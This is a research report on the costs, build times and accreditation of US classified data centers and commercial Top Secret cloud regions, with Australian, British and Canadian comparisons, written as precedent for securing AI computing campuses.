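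The budget lines for building security, perimeter security, construction security and the visitor and vehicle control centers total $70.5 million, about 5 percent of construction cost. Of that, $10.2 million is for construction security, which protects the site during building work. These lines probably leave out much of the cost of the SCIF itself. The Department of Defense describes SCIF construction as one of several "enhancements to the building for IT and security", and a separate line for building enhancements comes to $111.3 million. Counting all of that line as security would raise the security share to about 14 percent, but some of the money paid for ordinary computing needs.

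The itemized amounts are also rough. The Department of Defense used parametric estimates, which apply typical costs to a project's size and features before a full design exists. The Utah and Fort Meade forms both list exactly $19.38 million for site preparation, though the sites are very different, which suggests that someone copied the figure from one form to the other. The security amounts are therefore better evidence of what planners expected to spend than of what the Corps spent.

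### The electrical failures

Ten electrical failures damaged the Utah center in the 13 months to September 2013, according to project documents and officials cited by Siobhan Gorman in the Wall Street Journal that October. They were arc faults, in which current jumps through the air between conductors and releases enough heat to melt metal. Each caused up to $100,000 of damage, so all ten cost at most $1 million, less than 0.1 percent of the construction budget. The more serious problem was that the NSA could not safely run its computers on the power system.

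In September 2013 the contractors said that they had found the root cause of the failures and were installing equipment to fix it. A Corps construction manager also said publicly that the cause was known, but a team of Corps specialists considered the contractors' explanation unproven. The team had established the cause of only two of the failures, and it concluded that fast-tracking the project had bypassed normal quality controls in design and construction. The NSA said that the failures had occurred during testing and that it had mitigated them.

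Gorman reported that the failures delayed the center's opening by a year. That delay is measured from October 2012, when the first of the four computer halls was due to open. The February 2010 form and the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2012 Budget Estimates* (2011) both planned for the whole project to be completed in May 2014. The Department's *Military Construction Defense Wide* (2012) moved that date up to December 2013. In October 2013 the NSA was about to switch on some of the center's computers, so the first hall was a year late, but the whole project had not yet missed its planned completion date.

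The actual completion date is less certain. The contract record ends on September 23, 2013, but the tenth arc fault came two days later, so that date cannot mark a trouble-free handover. Some accounts give May 2014, the date planned in the two earlier budget forms. That may be correct, or writers may have repeated the planned date as fact. The budget forms cannot be used to confirm the completion date, because the last funding request for the project dates from February 2012, before the first arc fault.

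### Whether security rules caused any of the delay

The reported causes of the delay were all ordinary engineering problems. The failures occurred in electrical equipment that any data center of this power would need in some form, and the Corps team blamed a rushed schedule rather than security requirements. The Corps had called for an aggressive schedule before it chose a builder. If the pressure for speed caused the defects, AI campuses with even shorter schedules could have similar problems, whether or not they are accredited.

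Security rules could still have slowed the repairs. Outside experts would have needed permission to enter the site, and restrictions on drawings could have made it harder to share the electrical design with them. Gorman's account doesn't mention either effect. The NSA may also have done accreditation work during the repairs. Six months of inspections during a year of electrical work, for example, would have added nothing to the reported delay, but might have delayed a center with working power.

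Contract penalties would have been useful evidence of what caused delays, because the Corps would be unlikely to penalize a builder for a delay caused by the government's own security process. Winslow (2013) filed a Freedom of Information Act request, *Penalties and bonuses for NSA Data Center in Utah*, for a list of penalties and bonuses. The Corps forwarded the request to another agency.

The evidence suggests that engineering problems probably caused most or all of the reported year of delay. This finding is tentative because the government has not published when officials inspected or accredited the building. For the same reason, the Utah case provides no reliable estimate of how long it takes to accredit a data hall.

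### The computing center at Fort Meade

The NSA planned its High Performance Computing Center at Fort Meade, its headquarters, while the Utah project was under way. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers sought interested builders in September 2011 through its notice *High Performance Computing Center (HPCC), Fort Meade, MD* and was taking proposals by May 2012, according to its *High Performance Computing Center* (2012). It awarded a $564.7 million fixed-price contract to a joint venture of Hensel Phelps and Kiewit, according to AFCEA's *Fort Meade to Build New High-performance Computing Center*.

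The NSA described a 600,000-square-foot center with 70,000 square feet of computer space. Kiewit's *High Performance Computer Center (HPCC) 2* gives the total as about 570,000 square feet. The small difference may come from rounding or a change in design.

| | Utah Data Center | Fort Meade computing center |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main floor area | 1 million sq ft | 570,000–600,000 sq ft |
| Computer space | 100,000 sq ft | 70,000 sq ft |
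| Design IT load | 65 MW | about 60 MW |
| Construction project budget | $1,529.5 million | $860.6 million, later $792.2 million |
| Main contract | $1,251.3 million | $564.7 million |
| Planned completion | May 2014, later December 2013 | December 2015, later January 2015 |

The NSA planned to build both the Utah and Fort Meade data centers as SCIFs, but Fort Meade was to have 92 percent of Utah's computing power for little more than half the budget. On the forms that use the same cost categories for both sites, Utah's construction estimate is $581.7 million higher before contingency and fees, and electrical systems account for $423.7 million of that gap. Utah's form requires a dedicated substation for each critical battery backup system, and its solicitation requires generators and batteries for 100 percent of the load. Fort Meade's forms require backup generation only for "critical processes",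 although Kiewit describes the finished design's backup capacity as extensive. Utah's higher requirements for backup power are therefore the most likely explanation for much of the difference.

Security explains little of it. The 2011 form for Fort Meade lists $58.2 million for building, perimeter and construction security and the two control centers, only $12.3 million less than in Utah. That makes sense, because the cost of fences, gates and guards depends more on the site than on the power of the computers inside. A larger campus could spread those costs over many more megawatts, but the cost per megawatt of power and cooling equipment would fall much less.

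Kiewit reports that the center has TEMPEST protection and protection against the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which the budget forms do not mention. Its page is rare public evidence that TEMPEST measures are practical in a data center of this power. The center splits its IT load among several computer halls, and Kiewit does not say whether the TEMPEST measures involved shielding each hall, the whole building or only certain equipment. The page therefore cannot be used to estimate the cost of shielding.

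The Department of Defense first planned to start construction in December 2012, finish the first data center module in June 2014 and complete the rest in December 2015. Its *Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2013) dropped the separate date for the first module and moved full completion to an earlier date, January 2015. That date looks optimistic, because AFCEA reported an estimated contract completion date of September 1, 2015. Brown's *Ruppersberger Helps Groundbreak New NSA Computing Center* reported that, at the time of the groundbreaking, the center was scheduled to open in 2016.

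The NSA would have had the time between the end of the building contract and the opening to install computers and obtain facility accreditation and system authorization. None of these sources shows how much of that time was for each task, and all the dates are planned dates. As in Utah, the budget forms stop before the building was completed.

### Smaller agency projects

Budget books also list smaller projects, which are useful mainly for the cost of SCIF space. In 2011 the NSA planned a 28,000-square-foot SCIF addition to its Whitelaw Building at Fort Gordon in Georgia. The construction budget was $11.3 million, and work was planned from November 2011 to May 2013. The SCIF itself accounted for $7.6 million of the budget, or about $270 per square foot. The addition was a security operations center for staff, so it needed much less power and cooling than a server hall. Its planned construction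 time was still 18 months, the same as for the first module at Fort Meade.

The Fort Gordon form also shows that the government planned to spend $13 million from outside the construction budget on equipment, furniture, computers and "security fit-up", more than on the construction itself. A similar allowance for Fort Meade's computing center fell from $112 million in the 2011 form to $40 million a year later. None of the forms gives the amount for security alone, so the security share of either large center could be higher than the construction lines suggest.

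Agencies also upgrade older sites. The 2012 budget lists $9.3 million for power and cooling at a data center in Arnold, Missouri, owned by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. The NSA requested $219.4 million in the 2011 budget for a utility plant on the north side of its Fort Meade campus, separate from the computing center. When an agency builds a utility plant as a separate project, an estimate based on a single building's form can miss much of the agency's spending on power and cooling.

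### What budget records leave out

These forms are strong evidence of what the government asked Congress to fund, when it asked, and how much power and cooling it wanted. The contract records identify the price and the builder. Together they show that the government would pay for computing sites of about 60 megawatts under SCIF rules, and that builders would bid on them.

The forms are much weaker evidence about accreditation. A requirement to build a SCIF does not prove that an official later accredited the whole building, or even all of its computer halls. The forms do not name the accrediting official, give the storage type, draw the perimeter or list any waivers. The NSA would have little reason to build either center and then leave it unaccredited, so it is reasonable to infer that at least the areas holding SCI were accredited. The timing and conditions of that accreditation are unknown.

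The forms also omit the number and type of computers, and the only entry under "mission or major function" is "Agency activities are classified." Design power limits the equipment the NSA could run, but the agency may have filled the halls gradually or never reached the limit. The recorded failures in Utah occurred during testing, before the center was in full use, so they don't measure its reliability since then.

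Project names also don't reliably show which projects include data centers. The Department of Defense's *National Security Agency* (2025) lists requests totaling $981.6 million for fiscal 2026, none for a project called a data center. The largest are $500 million for a cryptologic center in San Antonio and $455 million for a replacement building at Fort Meade. In 2012 the NSA justified an earlier building in the same replacement program partly by the power and cooling demands of its equipment, so a project with a general name could include a large computer hall.

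## Top secret cloud regions built by American companies

Cloud companies generally pay for their own regions and recover the money through usage fees, so the military construction budgets that document the facilities in Utah and at Fort Meade do not include them. The public record consists mostly of contracts, rulings on bid protests and the companies' launch announcements. It contains fairly good dates for the regions and their authorizations, but very little about the buildings.

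### The CIA's contract with Amazon

In June 2012 the CIA invited bids for a commercial cloud to serve all 17 US intelligence agencies. The terms are public because a losing bidder protested the award to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). According to GAO's *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), the winner would install and operate a copy of its public cloud, modified where necessary, on government premises. It would have 270 days to reach initial operation. Agencies could then order computing from a fixed-price catalog, up to a total of $600 million.

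The CIA could have built its own cloud, as the NSA did in 2013. In Nextgov's *Daring Deal* (2014), a former intelligence official said that speed and innovation mattered more than money in the decision to buy. "Anybody can build a data center," the official said. The CIA wanted the steady improvements Amazon was making for its commercial customers.

The CIA chose Amazon on February 14, 2013. Amazon's evaluated price was $148.1 million and IBM's was $93.9 million, but the CIA rated Amazon's technical proposal much higher. The CIA graded security only as pass or fail, and both companies passed, so security did not decide the contest.

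IBM protested, and GAO upheld two of its objections in June. One concerned a sample job, processing 100 terabytes of data on a cluster of machines. IBM's final offer priced a single run per order, while the other bidders priced a year of continuous processing. The CIA scaled IBM's price up to 243 runs to fill the year, but GAO objected that the CIA didn't know how many runs Amazon's price would cover. The other objection was that the CIA had relaxed a security clause for Amazon alone. The clause required the contractor to commit to keeping its software free of viruses, and the CIA agreed to apply it only to software Amazon itself developed and provided.

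Amazon sued, and Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled in its favor on October 7, 2013. Wheeler (2013) wrote in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* that IBM had no chance of winning and appeared to have manufactured the pricing dispute, which IBM denied. He also agreed with the CIA that the virus clause was redundant.

The cloud went online around the end of July 2014, according to one unnamed source in Nextgov's *CIA’s Amazon-Built Cloud Goes Live* (2014). Neither the CIA nor Amazon would confirm this at the time. AWS has since said that the region, now called Top Secret-East, launched in 2014, and describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work.

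Amazon therefore launched the cloud about 17 months after the award, or just under 10 months after the court ruling. The shorter figure is a better estimate of how long the work took, because the eight months of litigation concerned procurement law rather than security. It may still be too short. In March 2013 the CIA overrode the automatic suspension that a protest triggers, so Amazon could have done some of the work before the ruling. Nextgov also described the cloud at launch as far from its peak capability.

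Officials told Nextgov that all the intelligence agencies had a say in approving the system, so its launch meant that the whole community had accepted its security. Sharing one cloud also increased the risk that a disloyal employee could reach other agencies' files, which the separate data centers had limited. Edward Snowden had leaked NSA documents only the year before. To address this risk, the CIA restricted access by each user's identity and logged all activity.

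### Amazon's later regions

Amazon opened a region for Secret data in November 2017. According to AIwire's *AWS Adds ‘Secret’ Region to CIA Cloud*, it was open to intelligence agencies and to contractors with access to Secret networks. Its tools matched those in the Top Secret region, so an agency could run similar software at both levels.

Top Secret-West followed in December 2021. Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* places the first region in northern Virginia and the second more than 1,000 miles away at an undisclosed location. The distance lets agencies keep working if a disaster disables one region. Amazon announced Top Secret-West after it was accredited, so its build and approval times are unknown.

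AWS announced the launch of a second Secret region, Secret-West, at its 2025 customer conference. On June 30, 2026, it launched a separate service, Secret Cloud for Industry (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). Some contractors could already use AWS's 2017 Secret region, so the new service probably changes how contractors buy or access classified computing.

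On the same day, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, announced a cloud for Secret/Restricted Data that it had established with Amazon. Restricted Data is a legal category that includes nuclear weapon designs, and it has its own access rules. According to NNSA (2026), this is the first cloud environment with an enterprise authorization for such data. It connects the agency's laboratories and factories and supports engineering, simulation and data analysis. It will also host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to apply AI to science.

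NNSA did not publish the cloud's size, cost or location, or say whether it runs in one of Amazon's existing Secret regions. NNSA's approval is still a useful precedent, because weapon designs resemble model weights more closely than intelligence reports do. Both designs and weights are technical files that could save a rival years of work.

### Microsoft, Oracle and Google

Microsoft started with Secret data, opening its first two Secret regions in private preview on April 17, 2019 (GCN, 2019). The regions were more than 500 miles apart and still awaiting accreditation, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Azure Government Secret private preview and expansion of DoD IL5*.

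In December 2019, the Pentagon gave Microsoft a 90-day authorization at Impact Level 6, its category for cloud services that hold Secret data. *Pentagon Issues 90-Day Impact Level 6 Accreditation to Microsoft Azure* (Edwards, 2019) reported that the 90 days were for pilot projects to test policies and procedures before the Pentagon considered a longer authorization. The longer authorization came in March 2020, together with one under ICD 503 and the announcement of a third region.

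Microsoft's Top Secret cloud has the clearest approval record of any commercial region. Microsoft announced it on December 7, 2020 (Sybert, 2020, *Microsoft Launches Top Secret Cloud Service; Tom Keane Quoted*). By then the company had "recently completed the buildout" and was working with the government on accreditation, according to Microsoft's *The broadest range of cloud innovation across US government data classifications*. Microsoft announced general availability on August 16, 2021 (Washington Technology, 2021, *Microsoft touts top secret cloud as 'generally available'*).

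In September 2020, Oracle announced its National Security Regions for Secret and Top Secret data and said that its operations center was already accredited at both levels (Oracle 2020). According to Oracle, the Pentagon authorized the cloud for SCI and for special access programs, which have similar restrictions, in February 2022 (Oracle 2022), and the intelligence community authorized it for SCI in August 2023 (Oracle 2023). Oracle also announced that the Pentagon accredited three of its regions for Secret data in April 2024 (Oracle 2024).

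Google instead offered a small, self-contained version of its cloud that could be installed at various sites. SiliconANGLE (2024) dates its general release to March 2023. Palmer, in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*, announced approval in April 2024 for the intelligence community at Secret and Top Secret, and for the Pentagon at Top Secret. Palmer (2025), in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance*, reports that Pentagon approval at Secret followed in May 2025. By then Google was also offering its Gemini AI models at both levels.

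### How long launch and approval took

The companies' starting points differ, so the intervals below are not direct comparisons of how fast each company worked.

| Service | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Amazon Top Secret-East | Contract award, February 2013 | Online, about the end of July 2014 | 17 months |
| Amazon Top Secret-East | Court ruling, October 2013 | Online, about the end of July 2014 | Just under 10 months |
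| Microsoft Secret | Private preview, April 2019 | 90-day Pentagon authorization, December 2019 | 8 months |
| Microsoft Secret | Private preview, April 2019 | Longer Pentagon authorization, March 2020 | 11 months |
| Microsoft Top Secret | Finished regions announced, December 2020 | Authorized and available, August 2021 | 8 months |
| Oracle | Announcement, September 2020 | Pentagon Top Secret authorization, February 2022 | 17 months |
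| Oracle | Announcement, September 2020 | Intelligence community Top Secret authorization, August 2023 | 35 months |
| Oracle | Announcement, September 2020 | Pentagon Secret authorization, April 2024 | 43 months |
| Google | General release, March 2023 | Top Secret authorization, April 2024 | 13 months |
| Google | General release, March 2023 | Pentagon Secret authorization, May 2025 | 26 months |

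Microsoft's Top Secret regions were approved eight months after it announced they were finished, which is the best available estimate of how long a finished commercial region waits for approval. The actual wait was probably a little longer, because Microsoft had completed the regions some time before the announcement. The approval process may also have started before the regions were finished, if officials inspected the buildings during construction. Microsoft used the word "accreditation" in December 2020 but didn't say whether the buildings, the computers or both still needed approval.

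In March 2026, an industry representative reported that SCIF accreditation takes 12 to 18 months. That period may start at a different point in the process, so the estimate doesn't show that approvals have slowed since 2021.

The intervals between Oracle's authorizations are harder to explain. Oracle received its Pentagon and intelligence community authorizations at Top Secret 18 months apart, which suggests that one authorization does not quickly lead to another, despite the policy of accepting other agencies' assessments. Oracle may also have added regions in between, or waited for a customer to request the second authorization. The Pentagon approved both Oracle and Google at Top Secret more than a year before it approved them at Secret.

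Government customers have asked for shorter schedules than most of these, such as the CIA's limit of 270 days. The Pentagon's Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, which Microsoft won in October 2019, required the winner to host Secret data within 180 days and Top Secret data within 270, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft Upgrades Classified Cloud Offering* (2020). Microsoft received its longer Secret authorization about five months after the award, with regions that were already in preview when it won, and its Top Secret authorization after almost 22 months. Amazon was challenging the award in court and the Pentagon eventually canceled the contract, so it is unclear whether the deadline applied in practice.

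### Sites and buildings

The kind of site is clear only for the CIA's first contract. Amazon installed its cloud on government premises, and the agency's chief information officer later said the CIA had put it "behind our guards, gates and guns", according to IBTimes UK's *The CIA's private cloud is 'pretty close' to invincible*. Amazon owned and maintained the hardware, but the record does not show whether the CIA provided a new building or converted an old one.

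The companies' descriptions of the later regions leave several possibilities open. Microsoft's "buildout" could mean new construction or new equipment in an existing building. Oracle says in a datasheet that its regions are in "highly secured ICD 705 facilities" but doesn't name the owner (Oracle 2024). Google's system can run in Google's own data centers or in forward locations near military operations. No company said in its launch announcement that it had converted an ordinary commercial data center into a SCIF. Such a conversion would be the closest precedent for upgrading an existing AI campus.

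The announcements are better evidence that commercial data centers can meet the SCIF rules. Microsoft's *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions* lists system authorization under ICD 503 separately from "facilities accredited to meet the ICD 705 standards." Amazon cites only ICD 503 for its Top Secret regions. Oracle says that its Top Secret data centers comply with the SCIF requirements, which is a slightly weaker claim than saying an official accredited them. The companies are describing their own products, but they would have little to gain from a false claim because the agencies that buy the service can check it.

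Microsoft also places its Secret regions in ICD 705 facilities, although Secret information does not need a SCIF unless it is also SCI. The company may have wanted to use the same building design for its Secret and Top Secret regions, or may have expected some customers to store Secret-level SCI there.

An agency probably sponsored Microsoft's Top Secret regions well before their launch, because the SCIF rules require a sponsor from the planning stage. Microsoft had finished the regions only weeks after it won a place on the CIA's second cloud contract in November 2020, so it must have started building before that award. If no earlier contract guaranteed enough orders, Microsoft took much of the financial risk itself.

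Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have together announced at least a dozen regions at the Secret and Top Secret levels. Amazon has four. Microsoft has three Secret regions and more than one Top Secret region, and Oracle has three Secret regions and also has Top Secret regions. The number of buildings is less certain. Each of Amazon's Top Secret regions has at least two availability zones in separate facilities, which implies at least four data centers, but regions at different levels could share a site.

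The companies' announcements do not give the megawatts, floor area or construction cost of any classified region, nor do they mention storage types or waivers. The CIA's sample job assumed large clusters of machines, but it was meant for comparing prices and is not reliable evidence of how many servers Amazon installed. These regions are therefore good precedents for approving commercial technology and operators, but they do not show whether officials have approved a commercial site as large as an AI campus.

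### How an isolated region runs

When a customer rents a server from a public cloud, the provider's control software checks the customer's identity, finds a free machine, starts it and records the charge. An isolated region cannot send requests to the provider's ordinary network, so it needs its own copy of this software and its own hardware to run it, as well as its own monitoring tools and support staff.

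Oracle's datasheet describes the arrangement in the most detail. The company's regions connect only to networks that the government specifies, such as SIPRNet for Secret data and JWICS for Top Secret, and not to the internet or Oracle's internal networks. Cleared US citizens run them around the clock from dedicated operations centers. The system for reporting faults also runs on the classified networks, because a description of a fault could reveal what an agency was doing.

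Classified regions still need new software. Oracle moves updates from less classified networks to more classified ones through controlled gateways called cross domain solutions. Microsoft has a similar service for software and other files, and the Pentagon has authorized it for transfers up to Secret, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Microsoft’s Azure Data Transfer Service Achieves DOD Impact Level 6 Provisional Authorization*. Developers can therefore write and test a program on an unclassified cloud, then move it up to run on classified data.

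Transfers out of a classified region are much more restricted than transfers in. Oracle says that no data may leave without the customer's authorization and "sanitization", the removal of information that the receiving network is not allowed to hold. Stricter control of outbound transfers would suit model weights, which an AI developer mainly wants to keep from leaving. It protects less against sabotage, because a harmful update could arrive through the same gateway as a legitimate one.

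Some of these regions may not meet the strict CNSS definition of an "air gap", which allows only manual transfers, because cross domain solutions commonly move files electronically through filters. A security standard for AI sites would need to specify whether it permits cross domain solutions.

New services usually reach isolated regions later than the public cloud because each needs approval for classified use. In March 2020 Microsoft's Secret cloud had more than 35 services, according to Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret accredited at DoD IL6, ICD 503*, while 101 Microsoft services had approval under FedRAMP High, a standard for sensitive but unclassified government data. By August 2021 the Secret cloud had 73 services, and the new Top Secret cloud opened with more than 60.

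These counts are only a rough measure of the delay. Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret expands DoD IL6 services, receives highest level information categorization* (2022) reports that the Pentagon had authorized "more than 60" services in the Secret cloud, fewer than the 73 Microsoft had counted a year earlier, probably because the earlier count included services the Pentagon had not yet approved. Oracle advertises the same services in every region, but its product page excludes some that are specialized or cannot meet the certification criteria.

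Customers may also want some of the delay. When the CIA's cloud opened, Amazon was making about 200 improvements a year to its public service. Nextgov reported that the intelligence agencies could adopt them as they saw fit, which gave their security staff a chance to examine changes first.

### Later contracts and what their ceilings mean

The CIA had relied on a single supplier, but in November 2020 it awarded its second contract, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), to five companies. The NSA chose Amazon in August 2021 to modernize its main data repository, but Microsoft protested, and in October GAO recommended that the NSA reevaluate both companies' proposals. After canceling JEDI, the Pentagon turned to several suppliers under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). Google was working for the Navy under that contract by May 2025, according to Palmer.

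| Contract | Companies | Date | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, first cloud contract | Amazon | Awarded February 2013 | Up to $600 million |
| CIA, C2E | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | Awarded November 2020 | Possibly "tens of billions" of dollars over 15 years |
| NSA data repository | Amazon | Awarded August 2021, GAO recommended re-evaluation in October | Up to $10 billion |
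| Pentagon, JWCC | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle as bidders | Pentagon named bidders in November 2021 | "Multibillion-dollar" before award |

As the contracts grew, the agencies were closing some of their own data centers. In October 2021, the intelligence community's acting chief information officer said the community was trying to retire these centers where appropriate and move to the commercial cloud, Defense One reported. Some classified computing that once appeared in construction budgets may therefore now appear only as cloud fees.

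A contract ceiling is the most that agencies may order, and they can order much less. The CIA guaranteed Amazon only $25 million, about 4 percent of the $600 million ceiling. Sources disagree about the period the ceiling covered. GAO applied it to the base period of just under five years, while Nextgov described it as the contract's value over up to ten years.

The money agencies do spend pays for several years of service, including electricity, staff, software, repairs and profit. The price of each order also includes some share of the cost of the building and servers, but the provider doesn't publish that share. Oracle says its classified regions require no capital investment from customers and cost them the same as commercial ones. If so, Oracle recovers any extra cost of security from its wider business or accepts a lower margin. Discounts make spending an even weaker guide to providers'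 costs. In June 2026, Amazon offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, according to Konkel.

A contract's ceiling can also be lower than the full cost of a site. The CIA provided the premises for Amazon's first region and may have paid for the land, walls and power supply from its classified budget. A provider can serve several contracts from one region, so no single contract has to cover the cost of building it.

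The dollar figures in the CIA's contract are an unreliable guide to the site's size. At Epoch AI's price of $44 million per megawatt of server power, the $600 million ceiling would correspond to about 14 megawatts, the $148.1 million evaluated price to about 3 megawatts, and the $25 million minimum to a little over half a megawatt. The real size could be outside this range.

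## Classified clouds in allied countries

Two US allies have published figures that American agencies and cloud companies withhold. Australia announced a minimum price and an opening year for its top secret cloud. Canada published the power and estimated cost of a data center for its signals intelligence agency, which intercepts foreign communications. There is much less evidence on Britain and Japan.

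| | Australia's Top Secret Cloud | Canada's planned data center |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Armed forces and ten intelligence agencies | Communications Security Establishment |
| Builder | Amazon | Not yet chosen |
| Cost | At least A$2 billion | CA$1.5 billion to CA$1.85 billion |
| What the sum buys | Buildings and cloud services | Design and construction |
| Term | Ten years | None announced |
| Sites | Three, according to press reports | One, not yet chosen |
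| Dates | Announced July 2024, due in 2027 | Tender due in 2027 |

### Australia's price and what it buys

On July 4, 2024, the Australian government announced that Amazon would build a cloud for the country's top secret data. Amazon's partner is the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's counterpart to the NSA. The government will spend at least A$2 billion (US$1.3 billion, according to Breaking Defense, 2024) on the cloud over ten years, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services to bolster national defence*. Ten agencies will use it to share intelligence, according to the Office of National Intelligence's *Australian Government Announces Top Secret Cloud* (2024).

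The A$2 billion pays for both buildings and services. Richard Marles, the defense minister, said that the government was investing it to "establish and operate" the cloud. In the Australian Department of Defence's transcript of the launch, *Press Conference, Parliament House, Canberra* (2024), Iain Rouse of Amazon's Australian business said that Amazon would design and construct the infrastructure and supply cloud software for the agencies to choose from. The Canberra Times instead reported that the A$2 billion was the cost of setting up the cloud and that the running cost was still unclear. Marles's description is better evidence, but he did not say how much of the money was for construction, so the price of the buildings alone is unknown.

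The words "at least" also matter. Unlike the American contract ceilings, Australia's figure is a minimum, so the final cost could be higher.

Spread evenly over ten years, A$2 billion would be A$200 million a year, about 8 percent of ASD's A$2.59 billion budget for 2026–27 (Australian Department of Defence, *Portfolio Budget Statements*, 2026). The budget tables do not list the cloud separately, and some of the money may come from the wider defense budget. The government changed ASD's planned funding by only A$22 million over four years, mostly because of exchange rates. The lack of a large addition for the cloud in May 2026 is weak evidence that its cost had not risen sharply by then.

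Greene (2024), in *Amazon wins contract to store 'top secret' Australian military intelligence*, reported that Amazon would build three data centers in secret locations across Australia, and The Canberra Times gave the same number. The government's announcement does not include the number of sites. Marles said the facilities would be "purpose-built", which is more than the American companies disclosed about their later regions.

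### Australian control of an American company's cloud

A local subsidiary of Amazon will run the cloud, Greene reported. Officials promised that the data would stay in Australia, but they did not say who would own the land and buildings. Brookes calls them Amazon's facilities in *AWS to build govt's $2bn Top Secret cloud*, but this may mean that Amazon runs them, not that it owns them.

At the launch, a reporter asked about the US CLOUD Act, a law that lets American authorities order American technology companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Rachel Noble, then the head of ASD, answered that the cloud would run under Australian law. Andrew Shearer, the director-general of national intelligence, called it "fully sovereign". Neither explained the legal arrangement behind these assurances. Storing the data in Australia would not be enough to protect it from the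 Act, so a better safeguard would be to give Amazon's American parent company no technical means of accessing it.

The planned network could help with that. Marles said the links between the data centers would carry only this cloud's data, and he broadly accepted a reporter's description of the arrangement as an air gap.

Australian rules apply instead of ICD 705. Noble said that the data centers, and the people with access to them, would meet the standard Australia already applies to top secret data. She did not name the standard, but it probably draws on the Protective Security Policy Framework, the government's general rules for protecting its information and buildings. Without the detailed requirements for the site, an outsider cannot tell whether the data centers' walls, alarms and shielding would satisfy an American accrediting official.

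The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) assesses and authorizes top secret networks, according to the Australian Department of Defence. ASD is Amazon's partner in the project and will probably also authorize the finished system. American agencies also authorize systems for their own use, but this dual role gives ASD a reason to want the approval finished on time.

The Australian government already has top secret data centers that it controls exclusively, and Noble said that some data would stay in them rather than move to the new cloud. Officials had yet to decide which data to move. An agency could therefore keep its most sensitive files in the government's data centers and use Amazon's cloud for material that many agencies need to share.

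Amazon's US nationality was partly an advantage. Shearer wanted the cloud to work with the systems of Australia's main intelligence partners, and Marles wanted "a common computing operating environment" with US forces. The choice shows that a government may trust a foreign company with its most highly classified data when the company comes from its closest ally and already serves that ally's intelligence agencies, though a supplier without those ties would be much harder to trust.

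### The Australian schedule

Marles said the cloud would be in place from 2027, and The Canberra Times reported a target of mid-2027, about three years after the announcement. Amazon brought the CIA's first region online 17 months after winning the contract, but the CIA provided the premises, whereas Amazon has to construct new buildings in Australia. Construction may account for most of the extra time, but the government has not published separate dates for building, accreditation and system authorization.

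The preparations also took years. Microsoft negotiated for around 18 months to build high-security data centers for the Office of National Intelligence, then withdrew in 2022, according to Capital Brief. Amazon began talks with ASD that year. If the project opens on time, it will have taken about five years from the start of Amazon's talks and at least six from the start of Microsoft's.

Australia's Department of Defence had a similar setback with data at the lower Secret level. It had planned to use a large commercial provider's cloud for a data program, but that plan failed and it had to set up its own. iTnews' *OneDefence Data program to miss June delivery* gives this as the main reason the program missed its delivery date. This case and Microsoft's withdrawal suggest that a government and a cloud company can lose as much time trying to reach an agreement as they later spend on the buildings.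 Build times counted from the contract don't include this period.

Little public information is available about progress since 2024. iTnews' *ASD signs $70 million AWS cloud contract* reports that Amazon was still developing the cloud when it won a separate three-year contract from ASD. That A$70 million contract is for public cloud services and should not be added to the A$2 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's later announcement, *Amazon data centre investment in Australia*, still refers to a partnership "to deliver" the cloud. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Corporate Plan 2026-27* promises technical capability for the intelligence agencies and armed forces. This could include the cloud, but the wording is too general to confirm its schedule.

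The three-year figure is therefore a plan. It will be a useful build time to compare with the American ones only if the government announces when the cloud opens and when officials approved it.

### British intelligence agencies and Amazon

Amazon also serves all three British intelligence agencies, according to *Why Amazon is building a ‘top secret’ $2 billion cloud*, an academic commentary republished by Startup Daily. The agencies are MI5 (domestic security), MI6 (foreign intelligence) and GCHQ (communications interception). Capital Brief also reports that Amazon has a British contract similar to the Australian one.

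*Australia's Digital Security Leap Forward*, a blog post by the data security company Virtru, dates Britain's top secret cloud to 2021. It dates the first American one to 2013, when Amazon won the CIA contract, but that cloud went online in 2014. The British date is therefore probably also the year of an agreement, and it doesn't show how long the cloud took to build.

These three accounts are mainly about Australia and mention Britain in passing. They are not official British statements, and they do not give a reliable cost, term, number of sites or security standard. Marles was also cautious when a reporter asked him how many other countries were taking the same approach, saying there were restrictions on what he could say about them.

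If Amazon's British cloud is already running, it is stronger evidence than the Australian cloud that a foreign-owned company can meet a country's top secret requirements. Confirming this would require a statement from the British government about who approved the cloud and at what classification.

### Canada's planned data center

In early October 2026, Defence Construction Canada, which manages building projects for the country's defense agencies, published an advance notice for a 60-megawatt data center. *Data centre for Canada's cyber spy agency to be built in Ottawa* (Pringle, 2026) puts the project's cost at CA$1.5 billion to CA$1.8 billion, while DCD's *Canada puts out Advanced Procurement Notice for data center in Ontario* gives the upper figure as CA$1.85 billion.

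The center's user is the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence agency. CSE told Pringle that the center would provide "additional secure computing capacity" for its operations. It gave no classification level or building standard and declined to disclose further technical requirements on national security grounds. Given what CSE does, at least part of the center will almost certainly hold classified data. But the agency also does unclassified work, so it may not need to accredit the whole building at the highest level.

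This project resembles the Utah Data Center more than Amazon's cloud regions. The government would commission the building and hire one team to design and construct it, as the US Army Corps of Engineers did in Utah. The planned power is close to Utah's 65 megawatts and Fort Meade's 60. Canada's notice is recent evidence that a signals intelligence agency still wants a large data center of its own, even though companies now sell top secret clouds.

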